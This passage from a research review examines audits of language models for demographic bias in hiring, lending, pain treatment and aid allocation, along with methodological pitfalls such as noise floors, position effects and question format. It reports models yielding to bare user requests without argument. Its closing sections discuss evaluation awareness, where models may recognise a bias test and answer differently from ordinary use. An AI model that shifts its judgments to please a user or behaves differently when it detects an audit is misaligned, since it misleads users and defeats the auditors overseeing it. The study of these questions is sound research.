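The flaws in the retold stories may inflate all these rates, but they can't easily explain the gaps between the two columns, because both used the same stories. Noise can't easily explain the gaps either, because three separate runs through each app gave nearly identical rates. Klem and Peters suggest that the hidden instructions in consumer apps encourage warmth, but their design can't identify the cause, and DeepSeek's result is in the opposite direction. Given these gaps, a low rate measured through the programming interface is weak evidence about what ordinary users receive.

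The researchers ran all four models with little or no reasoning where they could control it. Reasoning may help, as Wang found that DeepSeek R1, an older reasoning model, cleared both narrators in 49% of conflicts, compared with 66% for DeepSeek V3.

### When a cue should count

Whether a model should respond to a cue depends on whose decision it is. The injured footballer is deciding about their own body and career, so if they say they prefer the courageous option, good advice should take that into account. Some of the 12-point average shift on DailyDilemmas may therefore be appropriate. In the triage task, the same sentence is not a good reason to change the answer, because strangers don't lose their claim to rescue when the user would rather save someone else, and the user's happiness at the outcome is trivial compared with a life.

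A reported survey is at least evidence, though only of what people think. It could matter to a public body choosing a rule for its citizens, but the cue doesn't include who was asked or how, and a majority can hold an unjust view. If a model's answers follow a survey favouring the young in one session and a survey favouring the old in another, they aren't contradictory, because each session includes only one survey. Equally reliable evidence for either side should move a rational judge by the same amount in log-odds. A difference in size between the two shifts is therefore more suspicious than the shifts themselves, unless there is a reason to trust one survey less.

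The large shifts on BBQ are partly due to the removal of the correct answer. Without it, the model has to guess between two answers, and the story gives no grounds for either. A user who says "I personally think the answer involves young people" may know something about the situation, so following the hint can be reasonable.

Arguments deserve more weight than preferences. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) studies models that judge difficult appeals after hearing rival advocates. Suttle and Lillis note that a judge whom no argument could move would deny the parties a fair hearing, but one who always sided with the better advocate would be deciding on skill instead of merit. They therefore vary the quality of the advocates on each side while keeping the case the same. A model that yields to a bare request can't be defended as giving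 a fair hearing, because the request contains no argument.

A shift away from the answer a cue favours can have a moral rationale. In a small pilot by Blandfort and colleagues, GPT-5.2 chose which of two queues of visa applicants to process first, one listing an affiliation with a church council and the other with an Islamic centre. The model chose the church queue 89% of the time without a cue, but only 11% when told that the office had usually put church-affiliated applicants first. When the precedent favoured the Islamic centre, the rate rose to 98%. Both shifts fit the view that past favouritism could be a reason to help the group that lost out. But nothing in the prompt indicated that the earlier priority was unfair, and the model already favoured the church queue without any precedent. A model that ignored religion would have chosen the church queue equally often under all three prompts.

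## Audits that swap a name or a demographic label

A model can also favour a group without being asked to. Researchers usually test for this by changing only the name or stated identity of the person described, a method borrowed from studies of employers. In the best known of these studies, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They randomly gave each résumé a typically white or typically Black name. Employers called back 9.7% of the applicants with white names and 6.5% of those with Black names, so a white name raised the callback rate by about 50%.

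Bertrand and Mullainathan also varied the quality of the résumés. A better résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names. Employers may therefore have given less weight to résumé quality when the applicant had a Black name, although the difference between the two increases could be due to chance. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found a callback gap of about 2 percentage points between white and Black names.

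### What changes when a model decides

Researchers studying employers mostly compare averages over thousands of applications. With a model, they can submit both versions of one résumé a hundred times and measure how the name affects the model's judgment of that résumé.

An audit of a model is weaker evidence about applicants' prospects than an audit of employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan replied to real vacancies, so the gap they found describes what job seekers in two cities faced. A model has no vacancies to fill and can approve every applicant, so its approval rate doesn't measure anyone's chance of an interview. However, a model's bias affects an applicant at every employer that uses the model, whereas someone turned down by one biased employer can apply to another.

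The auditor also writes the prompt, choosing what information the model receives and what form of answer to request. Employers, by contrast, read applications in their own way. Two honest auditors can therefore test the same model and get different results because they wrote different prompts.

### Early results in both directions

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), by Alex Tamkin, Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, was one of the first large audits of a language model. It used prompts for 70 kinds of decision, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's age, race and gender. Claude 2 somewhat favoured women and non-white people, but was less favourable to people over 60.

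Gaebler and colleagues found a similar pattern using the résumés and interview transcripts of 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas public school district. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders, and asked models to rate the applicants from 1 to 5. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones.

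The district is racially diverse, so a model might have been matching teachers to pupils by race. Gaebler and colleagues tested this by replacing the district's name with that of a mostly white district in West Virginia, and GPT-3.5 still showed much the same differences. The differences also persisted when the prompt told the model to follow federal guidelines against discrimination.

Other audits found penalties for some groups. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) asked GPT-4 for numbers, such as how much to offer a named person for a used bicycle or that person's chance of winning a chess match. They combined 42 prompts with 40 names and ran each combination 100 times, for a total of 168,000 answers. Names associated with white men generally received the most favourable numbers, and names associated with Black women the least favourable. Most of the differences disappeared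 when the prompt included a numerical guide, such as the bicycle's estimated value. Descriptive details without a number sometimes reduced the differences and sometimes increased them.

An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, had five models write emails telling applicants whether they had got a job. The prompts didn't state the decision, so the models had to invent it. Across more than 2 million emails, the acceptance rates of the most and least accepted groups differed by 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the model. An, Acquaye and colleagues conclude that Hispanic men fared worst, which was true for three of the five models on the jobs that all five received.

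Their results also depended on how the prompt described the applicant. These are the acceptance rates for white applicants from one model, Mistral 7B:

| Description in the prompt | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|
| Highly qualified | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Somewhat qualified | 42.9% | 52.8% |
| Not qualified | 0.2% | 0.3% |

A man's name gave borderline applicants a 10-point advantage but made no difference for strong or weak ones. An audit that described every applicant as highly qualified would have missed this gap.

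The age of the models can't explain all these disagreements. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé audits of the same version of GPT-3.5, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias while the other found neither. The tasks may matter more. A model guessing what a stranger will accept for a bicycle has little information besides the name, so it may rely on statistical associations between names and wealth. A request to judge a job applicant more obviously raises the question of discrimination, which developers train their models to avoid. The lack of other information would explain why supplying a price estimate removed most of the gaps in the study by Salinas and colleagues, but none of these audits tested that explanation directly.

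A candidate's position in a comparison can also affect the choice more than the name does. In *Fragile preferences*, when GPT-4o mini chose between a man and a woman, it picked the woman 54.8% of the time and the candidate in its favoured position 92.8% of the time. An auditor who always put the woman in that position would have reported a very large bias towards women.

### A penalty that separate averages hide

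Most audits report one gap for race and another for gender. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) showed that this can miss differences between combinations of race and gender. They generated about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, drawing education, experience and skills at random from realistic distributions, and gave each a name that signalled race and gender. GPT-3.5 scored each résumé from 0 to 100. The table shows each group's average score relative to white men, adjusted for résumé content.

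| | White name | Black name |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | −0.303 |
| Women | +0.223 | +0.379 |

A Black name lowered a man's score by 0.303 points and raised a woman's by 0.379 − 0.223 = 0.156. The two effects average −0.074, which was not significant at the 5% level. The interaction, which is the difference between them, is 0.156 + 0.303 = 0.459 points, about six times the size of the average. Reporting only the averages would have suggested that GPT-3.5 favoured women and was nearly neutral about race, and would have hidden the penalty for Black men.

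The differences are tiny on a 100-point scale, but they can matter near a cutoff. If an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would get the job. Compared with similar white men, Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to be hired, white women 1.4 points more likely and Black men 1.4 points less likely.

*AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025) is the researchers' summary of the published version of the study, which added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. All five models favoured women. The researchers first write that most of the models penalised Black men and later that all five did, so it is unclear whether there was an exception.

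Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, tested a different kind of model, which ranks résumés by how closely they match a job description and doesn't write answers. These models favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. Black men again did badly, facing the greatest disadvantage. The preference may be much stronger partly because these models don't go through the training that teaches chatbots to answer carefully about race.

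Effect sizes can also mislead. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compares models' ratings of résumés for each combination of race and gender with their ratings of résumés without a name. It reports the gaps in Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation within each group. Values above 0.8 usually count as large, and some of these gaps exceeded 2. But a model often gives nearly the same score each time it reads the same résumé. If its scores for one résumé have a standard deviation of 0.5, a one-point difference on a 100-point scale gives a d of 2. Such a difference would be very consistent but might not change any decision.

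### Fourteen models screening the same applicants

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran the same test on fourteen models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to models released in April 2026. They collected about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of applicants for each, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model read one application at a time and answered yes or no on whether to offer the applicant a phone interview. A second test, on thirteen of the models, compared 48,048 pairs of men and women.

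The table shows which group each of seven models favoured, and by how many percentage points.

| Model | Share called back in race test | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 91% | White, 2.1 | Men, 1.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 25% | No clear gap | Women, 5.8 |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 48% | Black, 0.6 | Women, 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 42% | Black, 3.0 | Women, 0.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (2025) | 44% | Black, 1.0 | Women, 2.1 |
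| GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | 78% | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 65% | Black, 1.6 | Women, 0.7 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model that significantly favoured white names, and the only one that significantly favoured men. After a correction for testing many models, seven of the other thirteen still favoured Black names and six had no clear racial gap.

Gao and colleagues compare GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap with those found in experiments on employers, but the callback rates are very different. Bertrand and Mullainathan's gap of 3.2 points, at callback rates below 10%, is about 0.44 in log-odds. GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap of 2.1 points, at a rate of 91%, is about 0.26. Llama 3.1 8B has the largest racial gap in percentage points, but at its callback rate that 3-point gap is only about 0.12 in log-odds. In log-odds, GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap favoring white names was therefore about twice as large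 as Llama's gap favoring Black names.

Gao and colleagues interpret the results as a reversal between generations of models, probably caused by changes in training after pretraining. The evidence for a reversal is weak because they tested only one model from 2023. Claude 2, also from 2023, favoured minorities in the audits by Tamkin and colleagues and by Gaebler and colleagues. GPT-3.5 itself rated minority applicants higher when Gaebler and colleagues gave it the Texas teaching applications, though they used a slightly later version. The study better supports the finding that none of the thirteen newer models significantly favoured white names on this task.

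A model can react to names and still show a gap near zero. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, called back only the white applicant in 1,382 pairs and only the Black applicant in 1,421. These nearly cancel out, leaving a gap of 0.16 points. But the model called back only 13% of applicants, so in about three fifths of the pairs with any callback, it rejected one of two otherwise identical applicants. It may have reacted to individual names or been inconsistent. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero and treated the answers as deterministic, without rerunning prompts to measure the noise floor. In the gender test, the same model called back 45% of applicants. Gao and colleagues don't explain this change, which is far larger than any gap in the study.

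They also report race and gender separately. A model that favoured Black women and penalised Black men by the same amount would look neutral in their race results, so the study can't show whether the penalty An, Huang and colleagues found has disappeared.

### An audit of pain treatment

Doctors in the United States have long treated pain less thoroughly in Black and Hispanic patients than in white ones. In a November 2026 audit, Young and Matthews tested whether language models do the same. Each case had eight versions, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. The prompt either stated the patient's race and sex, as in "a 38-year-old Black woman", or gave only a name, such as Lakisha Washington or Greg Baker. The models rated the pain from 0 to 10 and chose a treatment.

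In a pilot, the case included the patient's own pain rating. Two of the four models copied it every time, and the other two copied it in 83% and 61% of answers. Young and Matthews replaced the rating in later cases with descriptions of behaviour, such as pacing or grimacing, because copied ratings can't be used to detect bias in a model's own assessment. The pilot result is still reassuring in one way, because doctors can undertreat patients by doubting what they report, and these models showed little sign of such doubt for any group.

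The main study covered 17 models in 24 configurations, because some models were tested with reasoning both on and off. They included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several large open models. All 24 configurations answered the researchers' own six cases, and 17 configurations also answered 50 cases that a clinician had written for the earlier Q-Pain dataset. Young and Matthews compared each of the seven other identities with a white man in the same case, using the same random seed where the provider allowed it. They made 1,386 comparisons in total, covering two ways of signalling identity and two or three outcomes, depending on the set of cases.

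None of the 1,386 differences remained significant after the correction across the whole study. Under a separate correction within each configuration and outcome, six did. All six were on the Q-Pain cases with stated identities and favoured Black patients. For example, with reasoning on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered Black men an opioid about 10 percentage points more often than white men. With names instead of labels, no difference remained significant after either correction.

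The pain ratings allow a strong conclusion. On the 50 cases, 237 of 238 differences were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point, and the remaining one only just missed that margin. The opioid decisions are less certain:

| Outcome on the 50 cases | Differences shown to be within 5 points | Within 10 points | Margin needed to include all 238 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered an opioid | 170 | 229 | 16.3 points |
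| Given the high dose | 118 | 222 | 15.7 points |

For comparison with human doctors, Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency patients with similar pain scores in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid, a gap of 11 points. Most of the comparisons on the 50 cases rule out a gap that large, but a few don't. The researchers' first study, of four models on the six cases, could not rule out differences of about 20 points.

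The clinician's reference answer to all 50 cases was to offer an opioid at the low dose, and nine of the 17 configurations offered one to at least 95% of the white men. When a case is this clear, a modest bias may not change the answer. Doctors have more discretion when the need for an opioid is doubtful, and a bias may show only in those cases, just as Mistral favoured white men over white women only when they were "somewhat qualified". To detect such a bias, an audit would need cases in which doctors disagree, along with some in which the right answer is to refuse an opioid.

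Using two names per group prevented a false finding on the six cases. Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than white men's. Almost the whole difference came from one of the two white men, Greg Baker, whose pain the model rated lower than anyone else's. The average difference from the other white man, Todd Walsh, was only 0.01 points. If Greg Baker had been the only white man, the results would have looked like a bias in favour of every other group.

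The recommended dose depended far more on the model than on the patient's identity. For white men in the 50 cases, Gemma 3 12B recommended the high dose 6% of the time and Llama 3.2 3B 93% of the time. A copy of Gemma 3 12B on a commercial service recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often than a compressed copy of the same model on the researchers' own computer. A hospital that relied on an audit of one copy could therefore get quite different treatment recommendations from another copy, even if both treated all groups alike.

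### Clinical audits that found effects

Other medical audits have found larger differences. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Medical Decision Making by Large Language Models* (2025), Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with different patient identities, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. The models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times more often than clinically indicated. They also suggested advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients labelled as high-income.

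These findings are compatible with the pain audit because the two studies changed different things and measured different decisions. Young and Matthews varied only race and sex, and asked about a complaint described in detail. Omar and colleagues included labels such as income, housing and sexual orientation, and asked about further tests and referrals, which leave more room for speculation about the patient. An income label should not change whether someone needs a scan. Homelessness is harder to classify as irrelevant, because a patient with nowhere to recover may need a longer hospital stay.

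Young and Matthews describe another audit, which checked models' triage decisions against what later happened to the patients. It found a similar division. Mentions of psychiatric history, homelessness or drug use led models to change patients' priority in harmful ways, while mentions of race, language or insurance did not.

Some reported effects may be partly noise. In an earlier audit of emergency triage by Young and Matthews, changing the patient's gender altered between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model. Other researchers found noise floors between 2.5% and 23.7% for six models making clinical decisions. The tasks differed, so these noise floors can't simply be subtracted from the triage rates, but the lowest rates in the triage audit could be mostly noise.

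*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, reports that 93.7% of the 16 studies that looked for gender bias found it. That count doesn't settle whether current models make biased decisions, because the studies used older models, including BERT, and several measured wording instead of decisions. One found that GPT-3.5 described men as more assertive and independent than women in letters of recommendation. This is a real bias, but it doesn't show that a model would treat men's and women's pain differently.

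### Agents and named users

A model that screens applicants might look up information or discuss a case with other models before deciding, and each step could add to a bias. Morla and colleagues built AgentFairBench to test this in hiring, lending and medical triage. They gave each profile names from six groups, one for each combination of three racial groups and two genders. The prompts asked the model to decide directly, to reason first, to imagine a debate between two reviewers, or to say whether it needed more information.

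The benchmark comes closer to testing prompts than agents. Each decision was a single answer from one model, the debate was imaginary, and requests for information went unanswered. Morla and colleagues acknowledge this. The measured differences did not increase steadily as the prompts became more elaborate, but the study can't show whether a bias would build up when an agent carries out many real steps.

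Morla and colleagues' most useful contribution is a correction to the noise floor for more than two groups. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of σ, two runs of the same prompt differ by 1.13σ on average, and the highest and lowest of six runs differ by 2.53σ on average. The spread across six groups will therefore be about 2.53/1.13 ≈ 2.25 times the difference between two runs, even if the names have no effect. In an earlier draft, they had taken a ratio of about 2.4 as evidence of substantial disparity, but nearly all of it came from comparing the spread across six groups with the difference between two runs.

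After this correction, they looked for a consistent order among the groups in 34 combinations of model, task and prompt. Four combinations, all in hiring, still showed one after a correction for multiple comparisons. In each, applicants with white men's names had the lowest average score, 1.4 to 2.7 points below the highest group on a 100-point scale. One of the four involved Llama 3.1 8B, which also favoured Black names in the audit by Gao and colleagues.

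The clearest difference in decisions came from a Claude Sonnet model, which advanced 50.0% of white men and 64.6% of Black women. The ratio of these rates, 0.77, is below the 0.8 threshold that US regulators use to flag possible discrimination in hiring. But there were only 24 profiles, each judged twice, so the difference is seven decisions out of 48. The ratio doesn't account for sample size, and a test this small can easily cross the threshold by chance.

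A chatbot may know its user's name, and that name could affect its answers to everyday requests that don't involve judging applicants. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Tyna Eloundou, Alex Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by sending ChatGPT the same requests under different users' names and having another model compare the answers. They found no difference in overall quality between groups, and fewer than 1% of the differences linked to names reflected a harmful stereotype. Stereotypes were more common in open-ended tasks, such as writing a story, and in older models.

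This method can detect when a model makes a story's character a nurse for a female user and an engineer for a male user, but it is less suited to detecting small shifts in advice. If a model recommends a salary of $81,000 to one user and $80,000 to another, neither answer contains a stereotype, and the difference could be noise. Only an average over many answers would show that one group regularly receives the lower figure, which is why Salinas and colleagues asked for numbers.

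### When group membership is relevant

All these audits treat the person's group as irrelevant, which is usually right for hiring and often wrong elsewhere. For example, before ordering a CT scan for a 30-year-old with abdominal pain, a doctor may need to order a pregnancy test if the patient is a woman, but that test usually makes no sense for a man. A model that recommends the same steps for both would pass an invariance test but give one of them bad care. Some of the decisions that changed with the patient's gender in triage audits may have been correct for this reason.

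In *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), Angelina Wang, Michelle Phan and colleagues argue that many fairness tests reward models for treating groups identically, even where the facts or the law differ between groups or where identical treatment would be unfair. They call the ability to recognise when groups should be treated differently "difference awareness". Their eight benchmarks contain about 16,000 questions, some of which call for different treatment and some of which don't. One score rewards a model for distinguishing between groups when it should, and another penalises it for distinguishing when it shouldn't. Both scores are necessary, just as a test of the doctor's disclosure needs to vary both consent, which should affect the judgment, and the day of the week, which shouldn't.

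Wang, Phan and colleagues tested ten models and found that common methods of reducing bias can make models less likely to recognise real differences. A developer who tested only by swapping names would see the gaps shrink and count this as an improvement. To notice the harm, the developer would also need cases like the pregnancy test, where experts agreed beforehand that the answer should change with the patient's sex.

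## How question format and recognition of the test affect results

Audits may disagree partly because they ask questions in different forms. One may ask the model to score a single applicant, while another asks it to rank four. A prompt can also reveal its purpose. Four applications that differ only in the applicant's name look like a test of bias, and a model may answer them differently from an ordinary request.

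### Demand characteristics

Psychologists first met this problem with human participants. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, used the term demand characteristics for all the cues that reveal an experiment's hypothesis to participants. These include rumours about the research, the experimenter's manner and the procedure. For example, someone who takes the same test before and after a treatment can guess that the experimenter expects a change.

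Orne argued that participants want to be good subjects and help the study succeed. In an informal trial, when an experimenter told acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour, they asked why. Others, who had agreed to take part in an experiment, asked where. But Orne also suspected that very obvious cues about what the experimenter expects can have the opposite effect, because participants may lean the other way in an effort to be honest.

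Later evidence suggests that the problem is small in online surveys. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told a random subset what the study was testing. One of the five, shown in the paper's online appendix, used a résumé with a name that signalled the applicant's race. On average, knowing the purpose did not change the results. Offering people money to give the expected answer changed some results but had no detectable effect across all the experiments combined.

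The blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) credits Sood with the objection that respondents may not have been paying attention. People who skip the hint can't act on it. That would explain why human surveys seem safe, but it wouldn't offer any reassurance about language models, which process the whole prompt.

### Why models may react more strongly

Survey respondents usually see only one version of a case. To help the researcher, they would have to guess which detail varies and what result the researcher wants. A model that reads four copies of an application under four names can see that the name is the detail that varies.

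Training may also affect results, because models have probably been trained on many published bias tests and developers train them to avoid visible bias. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) cites work by Hofmann and colleagues in which models expressed positive attitudes towards African Americans openly but made very negative associations when only dialect signalled race. Training on human feedback seemed to widen that difference.

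Mummolo and Peterson distinguish demand effects from social desirability bias, the tendency to give whatever answer looks best. The two can distort the results of a bias audit in opposite directions, because a participant who wanted to confirm the researcher's hypothesis would show bias, while one who wanted to look good would hide it. Since developers train models to avoid bias, hiding it seems the greater risk.

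### Rating and ranking appeals for help

Lukk built FairFund-Bench to test whether the form of the question explains why audits disagree. It contains 600 invented appeals for help with medical costs, rent or education. Lukk wrote 15 stories by hand, each in five versions that differ in the cause of the need, and combined every version with names from four racial groups and two genders (15 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 600).

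In one story, a person who has lost the use of a car can't get to work and falls behind on the rent. One version gives no cause. In another, the person had an accident, and in a third, they put off repairs until the car broke down. In two more, the person had an accident and got a drink-driving charge, and in one of these they started counselling afterwards.

Fourteen models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated single appeals from 1 to 5. They also ranked appeals in groups of two, four or five, and divided $10,000 among the claimants in each group. The table compares each minority with white claimants, and positive numbers mean the minority was treated better.

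| Claimants | Rating (points) | Ranking (positions) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 | No clear difference |
| Hispanic | +0.06 | −0.044 |
| Asian | +0.05 | −0.067 |

Asian claimants did better than white claimants in ratings but worse in rankings. The ranking penalty for Hispanic claimants is less certain, because its 95% interval just includes zero. Both ranking penalties are small. A difference of 0.067 positions is equivalent to dropping one place in one of every 15 prompts.

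In Lukk's design, models always rated appeals one at a time but ranked several together, so the reversal could come from the switch between rating and ranking or from the presence of other claimants. Having models rate several appeals in one prompt would help separate these explanations.

### Hiding a comparison with balanced placement

FairFund-Bench presents groups of appeals in two ways. In a transparent audit, the claimants tell the same story and differ only in the tested cue, such as the name. In a disguised audit, each claimant also tells a different story, so the prompt looks like an ordinary set of requests. The grid shows how Lukk arranges four disguised prompts.

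| Prompt | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, story 1 | Black, story 2 | Hispanic, story 3 | Asian, story 4 |
| 2 | Black, story 3 | White, story 4 | Asian, story 1 | Hispanic, story 2 |
| 3 | Hispanic, story 4 | Asian, story 3 | White, story 2 | Black, story 1 |
| 4 | Asian, story 2 | Hispanic, story 1 | Black, story 4 | White, story 3 |

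If a model ignores names but awards $600 more than average for story 1 and $500 less than average for story 4, the white claimant in prompt 1 will get $1,100 more than the Asian claimant. But over all four prompts, each group is paired with every story once, so the stories add the same amount to every group's average. Each group also appears once in every position, which cancels any advantage of being listed first. Any remaining difference between the averages comes from the names or from chance.

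This works only if the effects of story and position are additive. In the grid, story 1 comes first only when a white claimant tells it. If that combination had a special advantage, it would look like a preference for white claimants, much like aliasing in a fractional design. Lukk reduces this risk by reshuffling the races and stories for each kind of need.

### Dividing the money

In transparent prompts, most models gave every claimant the same amount. The median model did so in 100% of prompts, whether they varied race or gender. The main exception was Grok 4.20, which split the money equally in only about a third of the prompts that varied race. In disguised prompts, the median rate of equal splits fell to 2% for race and 28% for gender, and the average gaps between groups grew.

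| Average gap | Transparent prompts | Disguised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Race | $36 | $121 |
| Gender | $25 | $102 |

Lukk concludes that transparent audits understate the disparities that the same models produce when the comparison is less obvious.

Some of the increase may be noise. The figures average the size of each model's gap and ignore its direction, so random gaps don't cancel out. Suppose a model has no racial preference, but the difference between what two claimants in a prompt receive still varies with a standard deviation of $900 for reasons the grid doesn't balance. Over 120 prompts, the average difference will have a standard error of about $82, and its typical size will be about $66 even though the true gap is zero. A model that always splits the money equally has no such noise. FairFund-Bench could measure this baseline with disguised prompts in which all the claimants belong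 to one racial group but are sorted into invented groups, but it has no such prompts.

The cause of the need had much clearer effects. In transparent prompts, the models gave these extra amounts on average:

| Comparison | Extra money |
|---|---|
| Outside cause, compared with the person's own choice | $469 |
| Own choice, compared with a stigmatised cause such as drinking | $691 |
| Stigmatised cause with an effort to change, compared with no such effort | $795 |

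Grok 4.20 inflates the last figure because it gave $3,508 more to people who were trying to change. Without that model, the average would be about $586.

Lukk describes the effects of cause as several times to about ten times larger than those of identity. That comparison uses transparent prompts for cause but disguised prompts for race and gender. On a subset of disguised prompts, the median model gave only $165 more when the cause was external than when it was the person's own choice, and $100 more when the person was making an effort to change. Those amounts are close to the $121 racial gap, although that gap is an absolute difference and includes noise. Telling the models to consider who most deserved support raised the two amounts to $381 and $467, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the prompt.

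The direction was far more stable. With one negligible exception, every model favoured the more sympathetic cause on every task, whereas the racial effects changed direction between tasks. The models' preferences match those that surveys find in people, but Lukk doesn't treat this match as proof that the preferences are right. A charity may have good reasons to help someone whose own mistake caused the problem.

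### No reversal in hiring, lending or triage

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal also occurs in decisions about jobs, loans and emergency care. For each task, they took 12 applications without names from the benchmark by Morla and colleagues and added the 40 names Lukk used. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3.

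Their main test measured whether the difference between Black and white names in hiring changed between ratings and rankings. The difference changed by only 0.01 standard deviations, but the 95% interval (−0.15 to 0.17) is wide enough to include a reversal as large as Lukk's. None of the 36 planned comparisons across tasks, groups and question formats remained significant after correction.

Equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is smaller than a fixed margin, give stronger evidence. Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's results of 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings as their margins.

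| Task | Rating advantage for Black names (95% interval) | Ranking penalty of 0.067 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.047 (0.002 to 0.092) | Ruled out after adding data |
| Lending | 0.045 (0.016 to 0.074) | Still possible |
| Triage | 0.003 (−0.015 to 0.021) | Still possible |

The data rule out a rating advantage as large as Lukk's in all three tasks, though only narrowly in hiring, where the equivalence test's 90% interval ends at 0.084. The data don't show that the advantage is zero. In hiring and lending, it was about half as large as Lukk's, and the uncorrected intervals exclude zero. For rankings, the smallest effects the study could reliably detect were 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, so it would probably have missed a penalty of 0.067.

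Yes-or-no hiring decisions give a firmer result. The models shortlisted 56% of applicants overall, and they shortlisted Black applicants 0.2 percentage points less often than white applicants (interval for the difference: −0.5 to 0.2).

The studies differ in ways that could explain why only one found a reversal. Lukk's prompt asked for a strict order, while Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, and the studies used different subject matter and models. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave Lukk's original appeals to their five models, both effects had the same direction as before, but neither was distinguishable from zero. The reversal may be specific to appeals for aid, or partly due to chance.

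In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran found that a candidate's place in the list had an effect at least comparable to that of race or gender. Being listed first gave a candidate an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect on rankings was 0.049. The interval for the difference includes zero, so position was not clearly more important.

Rewording the instructions had almost no effect on the racial gap. The apparent 0.32-point penalty for Black names under reworded instructions disappeared when Vohra and Ravikiran compared the names on the same applications. They then redistributed the names so that every application carried names from each group equally often. Both rewordings changed the gap by only about 0.01 points or less.

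### When only a hobby differs

Lukk suspects that models split the money equally because they recognise an audit, and notes that when the appeals differed in the cause of need, the median model split it equally in only 3% of transparent prompts. But the cause of need is a plausible reason to give different amounts, so a better comparison would use another irrelevant detail.

Vohra and Ravikiran included such a comparison. Some of their prompts showed the same application four times, changing only the name and either a hobby or a neighbourhood. The four names were all associated with the same race and gender.

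| Type of prompt | Share in which models ranked the applicants equally |
|---|---|
| Same application, different races | 100% |
| Same application, different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% |
| Disguised comparison of races | 0% |
| Disguised placebo, with one race and invented groups | 0% |

The models gave equal ranks to identical applications whether the irrelevant detail was race or a hobby. They may have been following the instructions, which allowed equal ranks for applicants of equal priority. This supports a more charitable explanation Lukk also considers, that equal treatment is correct when two appeals differ only in something irrelevant.

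The experiment doesn't rule out that the models recognised the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked what the prompts were for, the models described the hobby prompts as tests of fairness or bias as often as the race prompts. Identical content and an obvious test always occurred together, so the experiment can't show which one produced the ties.

Because the applications in a transparent ranking are tied, a model that favours white applicants only when qualifications differ would pass every such test. Employers rarely receive four identical applications, so their results would depend on how the model behaves when qualifications differ, which the test doesn't measure.

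### Asking a model what a prompt was for

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that a prompt is a test. The simplest way to measure it is to ask the model what the prompt is for. In a fresh session, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had received and asked for the most likely purpose. One version of the question offered five options, including routine processing and a test of fairness or demographic bias, and another let the model answer in its own words.

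| Type of prompt | Chose "fairness test" from a list | Described a fairness test unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Same application, different races | 100% | 89% |
| Same application, different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 89% |
| Disguised comparison of races | 70% | 2% |
| Disguised placebo | 74% | 5% |
| Single application | 50% | 0% |

The disguise probably worked, because when the models answered in their own words, they described only 2% of the disguised audits as fairness tests. When they chose from a list of options, they picked "fairness test" for 70% of the disguised audits, but they also picked it for 74% of the placebos, which contained no racial comparison, so the list had evidently suggested the answer.

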